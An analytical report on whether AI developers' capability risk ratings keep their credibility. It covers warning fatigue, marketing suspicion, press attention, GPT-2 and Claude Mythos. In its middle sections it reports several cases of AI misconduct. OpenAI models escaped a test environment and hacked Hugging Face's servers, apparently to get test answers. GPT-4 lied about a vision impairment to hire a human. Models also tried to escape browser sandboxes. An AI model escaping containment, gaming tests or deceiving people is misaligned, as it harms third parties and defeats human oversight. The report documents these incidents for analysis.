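| The developer cannot rule out that the model reaches High | The developer already had evidence that ruled it out | Later tests show that the model lacks the ability |
| Without safeguards, the model would probably cause serious harm | The model circulates widely without safeguards and little harm follows | Little harm follows while the safeguards are working |

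A precautionary rating is hard to refute because it means only that the developer is unsure whether a model needs stronger safeguards. If Anthropic had later found that Claude Opus 4 did not need its ASL-3 safeguards, that would have resolved the uncertainty without showing that the original rating was wrong. A long series of such ratings is easier to judge. If later tests cleared nearly every model, outsiders could reasonably conclude that the developer was too quick to doubt its models' safety. But they can judge this only if the developer reaches final decisions on its provisional ratings.

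A developer should be readier to doubt when the stakes are higher, as was true for the road-salting companies. If a harm would cost a thousand times as much as the precautions against it, the precautions are worth taking whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1%. Almost all warnings issued near that threshold will be followed by no harm, even though the developer was right to issue them. A careless developer that rates everything High will have much the same record, so readers need to see the reasoning behind a rating to tell the two developers apart.

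People can also stop paying attention to accurate ratings. In their study of hospital alarms, Bonafide and colleagues called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's condition, and actionable if it was valid and the condition called for treatment or a consultation. Of the heart-rate alarms in intensive care, 95% were valid and 1% were actionable. Many High ratings may likewise be correct but give a regulator or reporter nothing to do. The nurses responded more slowly after non-actionable alarms, but the study did not separate the effects of valid and invalid ones.

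### How far eight quiet warnings should lower trust

Even if a rating is not a forecast, a complete absence of harm is some evidence about the company that issued it. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be a reliable or an unreliable source of warnings. If nobody took precautions, visible harm would follow 30% of a reliable source's warnings and 2% of an unreliable one's. The developer then issues eight warnings, and no visible harm follows.

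A reliable source would have a run like that with probability 0.70⁸, or about 0.058, and an unreliable source with probability 0.98⁸, or about 0.851. The reader's belief that the source is reliable should therefore fall from 50% to

0.058 ÷ (0.058 + 0.851) ≈ 6%

Now suppose that safeguards stop 90% of the harm, whichever kind of source it is. Harm then follows only 3% of a reliable source's warnings and 0.2% of an unreliable one's. The chances of eight quiet warnings become 0.97⁸, or about 0.784, and 0.998⁸, or about 0.984, and belief should fall only to

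0.784 ÷ (0.784 + 0.984) ≈ 44%

A reader who overlooks the safeguards lowers their belief that the source is reliable to 6%, when it should be 44%. They assume that each warning from a reliable source had a 30% chance of being followed by visible harm, when the safeguards had cut that chance to 3%. With safeguards this good, it would take about 95 warnings without visible harm to bring belief down to 6%.

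People can easily mistake the absence of visible harm for evidence that a warning was wrong, because nobody sees an attack that a safeguard prevented. For example, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, mocked Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model by observing that two months later "the world has not ended". He also noted that Anthropic had added guardrails before releasing it. The company had restricted the model to selected partners for those two months, so the absence of visible harm showed little about what an open release would have done.

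The correction for safeguards depends on how strong the evidence is that they work. A reader who thinks it equally likely that they stop 90% of harm or none of it should end up at about 31%. OpenAI reported that, on its own set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures cover only one layer of protection and don't measure the share of harm prevented.

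A developer also cannot cite the absence of visible harm as proof that it was right. Even with effective safeguards, eight warnings followed by no visible harm slightly lowered the reader's belief. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the warnings as independent. Real ratings overlap because the same company applies similar tests and safeguards to closely related models within a few months of each other, so eight ratings provide less evidence in either direction than eight independent warnings would.

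### GPT-2 and the warning critics remember

Marcus traced Anthropic's conduct back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built when several of Anthropic's future founders worked there. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI withheld the trained model and released a much smaller one, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It wrote that people might use such systems to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing.

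OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. The announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous to release", which people now associate with GPT-2.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' response as largely negative, with some saying the model was nothing special. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that other researchers considered the decision a smart precaution.

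OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that the intervals allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Some of that research supported the original concern. In August OpenAI described a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked some of the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

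When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI still concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models with outside researchers, was likely to be a foundation of responsible publication. It had kept to its schedule even after others released larger models, to give future developers a test case.

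By the definitions above, OpenAI was largely right about what GPT-2 could do, but its fear of misuse was not borne out in the months it monitored. Safeguards do little to explain why, because more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated the model, and OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people could do so without its help. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said at the time that the staged release was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to copy. Critics can therefore fairly count GPT-2 as a warning that came to little, but one hedged warning about persuasive text is weak evidence about a cybersecurity rating seven years later.

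People judge one kind of warning by the record of others. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, sets AI researchers' estimates of human extinction beside Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear and Elon Musk's that a man would walk on Mars. Jones regards AI-built bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure as serious risks, but complains that constant hyperbole weakens warnings about them. If other readers reason as he describes, a developer's risk rating can lose credibility because of forecasts the developer never made.

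### Evidence from 2026 that the warnings were right

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable research prototype.

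OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and concluded that abilities measured in tests "do apply in real-world settings". The incident directly supports the cybersecurity rating, because the models did something close to what OpenAI's definition of High describes, against a real company. Several models took part, so the whole intrusion can't be attributed to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test and left its usual protections off, so the incident was a rare look at what such models might do without safeguards. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the intrusion. The company was assessing its own work, but if it was right, the lack of similar incidents among ordinary users is weak evidence that the High rating was undeserved.

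The incident confirmed only some of the risks behind the ratings. No criminal directed the models, the damage was far below the catastrophic scale that OpenAI's framework addresses, and a break-in at a technology company is not evidence for or against the biology ratings.

Evidence about cyber abilities had been building since the spring. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI had offered samples of text in 2019, while Anthropic could point to working attacks and to a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People outside the AI companies had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously poor until "the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such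 reports.

One confirmed harm should change belief in a source much more than one month without visible harm. In the worked example, harm is 15 times as likely to follow a warning from a reliable source as one from an unreliable source, with or without safeguards. A single case would raise belief that the source is reliable from 6% back to about 50%, or from 44% to about 92%. The Hugging Face incident was milder than the harms the ratings concern, so it justifies a smaller change, but under good safeguards each warning followed by no visible harm shifts the odds by less than 3%.

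It is less certain that people revise their opinions this way. In the 2017 hospital study, nurses responded faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention, which suggests that a confirmed warning can restore attention. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments, however, participants who began with a run of poor forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved. Jones's article appeared in October, almost three months after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion, but does not mention the intrusion.

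## Whether designations are marketing

Some readers discount a risk rating because they think the company gains from it. A developer that rates its model High is also saying that the model is powerful, which is a selling point. This suspicion does not depend on repetition or false alarms, since someone who sees ratings as advertising will distrust the first as much as any later one.

### Criti-hype and its later versions

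The usual word for this suspicion is "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in a 2021 essay, defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the essay to fears about AI. In Vinsel's definition, a company first exaggerates what its product can do, and a critic then accepts the exaggeration and worries about the consequences. By 2026 writers were using the word for warnings from inside the companies, with different complaints in mind.

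Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that warnings about AI attract investment. In his view, a technology that could end humanity must be important enough to deserve enormous sums, and the danger gives developers who consider themselves careful a reason to build it before someone worse does. Seymour was writing about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there and put that risk above 10% within a decade. He thinks both of them believe what they say.

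Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, extends the argument to customers in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails". He notes that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development appeared in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That sequence is good evidence that warnings do not scare investors away, but it does little to show that warnings attract investment, since chatbots were also gaining huge numbers of users in those years.

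Jones argues that the main damage is to public judgement. He says journalists repeat insiders' estimates without asking for evidence, while copyright theft, bias and environmental damage get less notice. He writes that when a new catastrophe is announced, he cannot tell whether it is real or whether a company is about to list on the stock market. He also suspects that companies ask for regulation because they want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Zitron (2026) similarly complains that Coxon spoke at length about uncontrollable machines but did not mention the deaths that news reports and lawsuits have linked to ChatGPT.

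The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* asks AI developers to behave like ordinary consumer companies, which explain a product's benefits, justify its cost and promise that it will do no terrible harm. But ordinary companies also print hazard labels and recall faulty products, and people blame them when they stay silent about a known danger. Newport's advice works only if the danger is imaginary, which is disputed.

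### Extinction forecasts and tier ratings

Nearly all of this criticism targets forecasts of human extinction. Hubinger's 10% is one person's estimate of something that may happen over a decade, and no experiment available today could check it. A tier rating concerns what a model can already do, so anyone with access to the model can test it.

Some of the arguments therefore do not apply to risk designations. Seymour's main objection to extinction scenarios is that a language model has no goals of its own. Even if he is right, a criminal could direct a model to break into a hospital's network. The complaint about vagueness does not apply well either, because system cards report scores, thresholds and methods.

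Jones's complaint about everyday harms does apply here, though for a reason he does not give. OpenAI's framework covers only catastrophic harm, so a model could do a great deal of ordinary damage without affecting its rating. A reader who treats the rating as a measure of overall safety will overlook that damage.

Quanta Magazine's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticizes system cards directly, calling the frightening stories in them "the best advertising money can't buy". Its main example comes from the card for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. As the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story on television, GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it hired a person through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, supplied an account,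 a credit card and the false name Mary Brown, and reminded it of its task when it lost track. The model did make up the impairment, but OpenAI's card left out the researchers' prompts and help.

The example shows that a card can report a real event and still mislead, but it concerns an anecdote, while a tier rating depends on test results. The closest equivalent for a rating would be a card that gave a score without disclosing how much help the model had received, which became the central question about Claude Mythos.

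### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons. The model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon. It wanted defenders to have a head start, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses.

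Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The announcement did not include a risk tier, and Anthropic instead conveyed its warning by limiting who could use the model.

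Reactions were divided from the start. The developer Simon Willison approved of the restricted release in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), describing a company giving the software industry time to prepare. Naureckas, in *The AI Mythos* (2026), quoted Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who described "too dangerous to release" as a move the industry had used before, with GPT-2. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the number of flaws extraordinary in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). But in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

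### Marcus's three objections

The most specific criticism came the day after the announcement, when Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that he felt "we were played". He still took the demonstration as proof that better regulation and technical defences were needed.

His first reason was that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life by switching off sandboxing, the barrier that stops an attacker who breaks into one part of a program from reaching the rest. Later evidence supports his view that such barriers matter. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker usually has to chain several serious flaws together to take over the Firefox browser. Mozilla's logs also show AI models repeatedly trying to escape by a route that its engineers had already closed off.

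The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view of the limits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

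Marcus was therefore right that the April evidence was a proof of concept, but the gap he identified did not last long. Three months later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a real company, and by September Astra had broken out of a hardened browser with its defences on.

Marcus's second reason was that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. Fort, whose company AISLE sells a rival system for finding flaws, supported this claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicized and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models recognized one of the flaws, but only one model fully worked out a second, subtler flaw.

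Mythos had to search for the flaw, whereas the small models were given the right piece of code, which removes much of the work. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show that small models could find and exploit a flaw from start to finish. He also followed a reader's suggestion to run the models on code in which the first flaw had been fixed, and most of them still reported it. A tool that did this would overwhelm programmers with false reports, and Fort argued that a well-designed system around the model has to filter them out.

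*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a 2026 essay by a penetration tester, describes a later test by the security company Semgrep under conditions closer to Anthropic's. Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. Fort's result is better evidence about how to build security tools cheaply than about whether Mythos was ordinary.

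AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro performed about as well as a Claude model released five months earlier. The institute cautioned that this did not predict how quickly open-weight models would match the more recent jump made by Mythos. If the lag is short, there is less reason to withhold a model for long and more reason to give defenders early access, because they have less time to prepare.

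The third reason was that Mythos was only incrementally better than earlier models. Whether this is true depends on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available and much cheaper to run, did about as well as Mythos on AISI's company-network attack. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two. The penetration tester concludes that Mythos was probably far better at finding and exploiting new flaws but not much better at hacking in general.

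Some early results may have understated the model's abilities. A reader of that essay pointed out that AISI had first tested an early version of Mythos, which failed a simulation of an industrial control system. A newer version that AISI tested in May completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency*.

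### What happened in real software

Software maintainers offered a different sort of test, since they can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. The strongest result in Anthropic's favour came from Firefox. After using Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release, of which it classed 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla credited both stronger models and its own improved system for directing them, so the increase cannot be attributed to Mythos alone.

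The strongest result against Anthropic came from curl, the data-transfer program that Daniel Stenberg maintains. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reported that Mythos had found a single low-severity vulnerability. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", as reproduced on the link blog bubbles.town. Curl is a hard target because its maintainers and many AI tools had already checked it thoroughly. But that cannot be the whole explanation, since AISLE's system found six more confirmed flaws in curl after Mythos had finished, according to Fort's reply to the penetration tester.

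Anthropic's own figures suggest that both results could be right, because the flaws Mythos flagged were usually real but often less severe than it rated them. In its May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

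Curl's maintainers later saw a more extreme form of the same pattern. In November an Anthropic scanning service, which uses a model the company does not name, sent them 45 reported vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He judged the reports to be high quality but thought the service labeled things as vulnerabilities far too readily. The project had also adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the share it confirmed.

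Schneier also objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said that most were still within the usual 90 days allowed for fixing a flaw before it is published, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Slow repairs are better evidence that volunteers are overworked than that the flaws are imaginary. Schneier's stronger objection was that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it had not released.

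Few of those who judged Mythos were disinterested. Fort sells a competing product, and the penetration tester found that Schneier advises Fort's company. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench, and Mozilla had worked with Anthropic since before the announcement. AISI and Stenberg had the least to gain. AISI tested attacks on weak networks, while Stenberg looked for new flaws in some of the most heavily checked code in the world. Overall, the evidence supports a real advance in finding and exploiting flaws, but not the view that Mythos was unique or could bring down well-defended systems that spring.

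### How much a motive should matter

A statement can benefit the company that makes it and still be true. Serazio makes this point about extinction warnings, which he thinks can be "both alarmist and advertising". A motive to exaggerate should still lower the weight a reader gives the company's word, and the reader can use Bayes' rule to work out by how much.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has High abilities, and the developer gives a High rating to 99% of models that have them. If the developer also gives a High rating to 10% of models that lack them, a High rating should raise the reader's estimate to 91%. If the hope of publicity leads the developer to give a High rating to 60% of the models that lack them, the estimate should rise only to 62%.

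An independent laboratory then examines the model with a test that detects the ability in 90% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that do not. A positive result raises the suspicious reader's estimate that the model has the ability from 62% to 94%. The percentages are invented, but they show why arguments about the company's sincerity matter most before outsiders have tested the model and make little difference afterwards.

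### What a warning costs the company

A reader without access to an independent test can consider what the developer gave up to issue the warning. The economist Michael Spence developed the theory behind this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing. If a degree were equally easy for everyone, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

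The same reasoning applies to a developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous. Let V be what the developer gains from being believed, and R the revenue it loses by not releasing the model. If the model really is dangerous, releasing it would also expose the developer to an expected loss L from lawsuits, repairs and damage to its name. Withholding the model avoids that loss, so it costs an honest developer R − L and a bluffer the full R. The warning is convincing when

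R − L ≤ V < R

If R is $100 million, L is $50 million and V is $60 million, an honest developer pays $50 million to gain $60 million. A bluffer would pay $100 million for the same gain, so it would do better to release the model and say nothing.

A bare label costs an honest developer and a bluffing one almost nothing, so both will use it if it brings any publicity. A label backed by safeguards is more expensive at first, but once a company runs those safeguards on every product, one more High rating adds little to its costs. Suppose the extra cost falls to $5 million for both developers. The gain from being believed also falls, because a rating that every competitor has does little to set a product apart, but if that gain is still $10 million, bluffing is profitable. High ratings therefore became weaker evidence of sincerity as they became standard, even where the safeguards behind them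 were as strong as before.

By this measure Mythos was a fairly costly warning, though less costly than it looked. Anthropic gave up general sales for nine weeks, until it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards on 9 June. The $100 million in credits was valued at list price and presumably cost Anthropic less to provide. Restricted access also brought in some very prominent customers, and partners who used up their credits paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing a week before the public release (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

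Refusals are a longer-lasting drawback. Safeguards that block attackers also block security professionals, which Anthropic acknowledged by setting up a programme through which these professionals could apply for fewer restrictions. In October Anthropic expanded the programme to three tiers of access, a sensible change that also reduced the problem for the customers most likely to complain. OpenAI's decision to delay parts of Astra's development is another drawback, since a label alone would not have required it.

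Legal exposure can discourage both honest and false warnings. A published High rating can help someone who sues after an accident, because the company cannot claim ignorance. That liability falls more heavily on a developer whose model really is dangerous, so it discourages honest warnings. A penalty for false statements discourages bluffing, since only a developer that bluffs should have to pay it. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, created such a penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk, but its fines of up to $1 million per violation are small compared with the value of a frontier model.

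Competition can also discourage honest warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous ability only after it has verifiable evidence. The warning also lets a rival infer the laboratory's progress, and the rival may make its next investment sooner. More advanced laboratories lose more from being chased, so in the model they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but it also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. A confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce that effect.

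Ding and the marketing critics agree that a warning reveals that a company has a powerful system, but they disagree about whether this helps the company. The critics emphasize that power attracts investors and customers, while Ding emphasizes what the company loses to competitors by revealing it. Companies deal with all three groups, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. If the loss to competitors often outweighs the gain from investors and customers, the public hears too few warnings from the leading laboratories, and the ones it does hear are a poor guide to who is ahead.

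Spence's theory is also limited because making a sacrifice to give a warning shows that the sender believes it, not that it is true. Coxon gave up his job and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". That is some evidence that he was sincere, which Seymour had already granted, but very little evidence about extinction. Anthropic offered better evidence for some of its claims about Mythos. For flaws it could not yet describe safely, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document that someone can later use to check that the document has not changed. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the details, anyone can confirm that it already had them in April, because it could not have produced the matching hash without them.

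### Predictions that could separate advertising from accuracy

The marketing and accuracy explanations both predict many ratings, issued at launch, for models that sell well. The table lists some predictions on which they differ.

| | If ratings are mainly advertising | If ratings are mainly accurate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Often fail to find the ability | Usually find it | AISI and Mozilla found it; curl's maintainers found little |
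| Choice of tier | As high as the developer can get away with | As high as the evidence goes | OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol; Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 |
| Embarrassing results | Left out | Reported | GPT-4's card omitted the researchers' help; Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk |
| Costly safeguards | Dropped once the publicity fades | Kept while the danger lasts | Anthropic still sent some queries to a weaker model in November |
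| Sales and investment | Rise because of a new rating | No particular effect | Nobody has measured this |

The results of outside tests are the most important evidence here because they bear on whether the ratings are true. They count against the claim that the company invents the danger as marketing, but are compatible with the milder claim that the ability is real and the company describes it in the most impressive terms available.

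A developer's choice of High over Critical is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because Critical also brings burdensome duties while a model is still in development. A company that cared only about appearances would find High the most attractive rating, since it sounds serious and adds little work once the safeguards are in place. A long run of High ratings is therefore as consistent with such a company as with an honest one.

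Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk is harder to explain as promotion than a claim about capability. A model sounds valuable if it can find flaws in any browser, but it is a worse product if it might act against its owner's wishes. Quanta's essay makes the related point that a machine with a real will of its own would be less useful than today's tools. If every alarming statement were salesmanship, few should describe risks that make the product worse.

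The last row, which covers the central claim of the marketing account, is the only one with no evidence. Seymour and Serazio describe a plausible way for fear to lead to investment, but neither compares investment or sales before and after a warning. Such a study would be difficult because ratings usually come out on the same day as the product.

### How developers answer

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after its co-founder Jack Clark wrote about his worries about AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* said that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with Sacks on this, because such talk makes the companies look more valuable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company would "keep being honest and straightforward".

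Amodei gave a fuller answer in August 2026, in remarks that Willison (2026) quoted. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but did not think that he or other leaders had caused it by warning about risks. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to take advantage of them. A cheerful advertising campaign would not help, he said, because most people think even the promise that AI will cure cancer is deceptive.

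Amodei was answering a different charge, that warnings turn people against AI, and his reply does not settle whether they also help to sell it. But it implies that if people distrust good and bad news from the industry equally, a developer cannot restore trust in its ratings by changing their tone or issuing fewer of them.

Anthropic's defence of the Mythos decision was more concrete. In May it said it had not released such a model because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. A critic could call that suspiciously quick, but the release was also consistent with Anthropic's plan, announced in April, to develop the safeguards on a less dangerous model first. The dates alone are not enough to tell which reading is right.

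### When suspicion leads to testing

People who distrust a rating may still pay close attention to it. In the case of Mythos, suspicion of Anthropic's announcement increased scrutiny of the model, and the people who doubted the company looked harder than those who believed it. Fort published his experiments, and a correction to them, within two days of the announcement. Semgrep then tested Fort's claim. Stenberg let someone scan his code and published the result.

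That response depended on special circumstances. Mythos was in the news, the testers had the skill to check it, and maintainers can confirm a software flaw and describe it publicly once it is fixed. Outsiders cannot check biology ratings in the same way. Few people are qualified to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and those who are cannot safely publish the most convincing evidence. A reader who suspects that a High rating in biology is advertising has little evidence beyond the developer's word and a short summary of what its chosen testers found.

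## Whether journalists and the public still notice

OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity drew its own news stories in September 2026. When two more models received the same rating in November, most launch stories mentioned it in passing or left it out. That fits with repetition dulling attention, but OpenAI also announced the ratings very differently, and this comparison covers only a few articles.

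### How to measure attention to a rating

The share of launch stories that mention a rating in the week after the developer announces it is a better measure of press attention than the number of mentions, since ten mentions are a lot among 20 stories and very few among 200. It is also useful to record how early the stories mention the rating and whether they explain what it means. Follow-up stories in later weeks show whether interest outlasted the announcement.

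Raw counts of coverage also include articles that reflect a company's publicity more than a journalist's judgement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), for example, names OpenAI as its source and condenses the company's launch post into eight paragraphs.

News of a rating often comes out before the formal announcement. OpenAI told Axios in August that Astra might reach Critical, more than three weeks before confirming it. A count of news stories that started in September would miss the earlier coverage and understate the response.

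Google Trends, the usual source of search data, could show whether ordinary readers looked for more information, but it reports searches relative to the busiest point in the chosen period, not the number of people searching. Searches for "High", "Critical" or "Astra" may also be unrelated to AI, because these words have many other meanings.

The comparisons below use fewer than 20 hand-picked articles in all, so they illustrate how coverage can change but can't measure how much it did. If the share of launch stories that mention a rating fell from 90% to 60%, a researcher would need about 32 stories from each launch to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

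### What reporters did with the first ratings

Some journalists scrutinized Anthropic's first use of ASL-3 safeguards, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to "synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". On the same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete found no public definition of ASL-4 in the current policy.

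Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article was published, Anthropic added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete updated the article but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level, and that these were still missing. The reporter also asked why the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was supposed to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, seemed to be behind schedule.

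Little of that reporting depended on the ASL-3 label being new. A reporter could have compared Anthropic's policy with its promise at any later ASL-3 launch, but the first launch gave editors a reason to publish the comparison.

OpenAI's warning about cybersecurity in December 2025 also got its own story, two months before any model had the rating. The company gave its report to Axios first. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* included an interview with OpenAI's Fouad Matin, who attributed the danger to models' ability to work for long periods without help. He added that a defended network would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

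The Axios article described Critical as the level "at which models are unsafe to be released publicly", but OpenAI's framework allows a release if the safeguards are strong enough. Nine months after the article, OpenAI released a Critical model. Anyone who had learned the term from Axios had good reason to find that alarming.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of OpenAI's fast models to be rated High. Three other OpenAI models already had that rating in cybersecurity, so an editor could reasonably have left the new rating out of a launch story. The early cases show how much work reporters put into covering a new kind of rating, but establishing a decline in coverage would also require counting the stories about later models.

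### Astra's Critical rating in September

The best comparison is between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, because both were designated Critical in cybersecurity and launched less than three months apart.

OpenAI published a separate post about Astra's rating on 1 September, two days before the launch, and briefed reporters the same day. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* put the rating in its second paragraph and quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, on what a model at that level could do.

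In Fortune's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) mentioned the rating only in the eighth paragraph, but her whole article was about the danger behind it. She covered the delayed release, the small group of testers with full access, and the two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face intrusion. She also noted that Astra had complied with 8.5% of the improper requests in one of OpenAI's tests.

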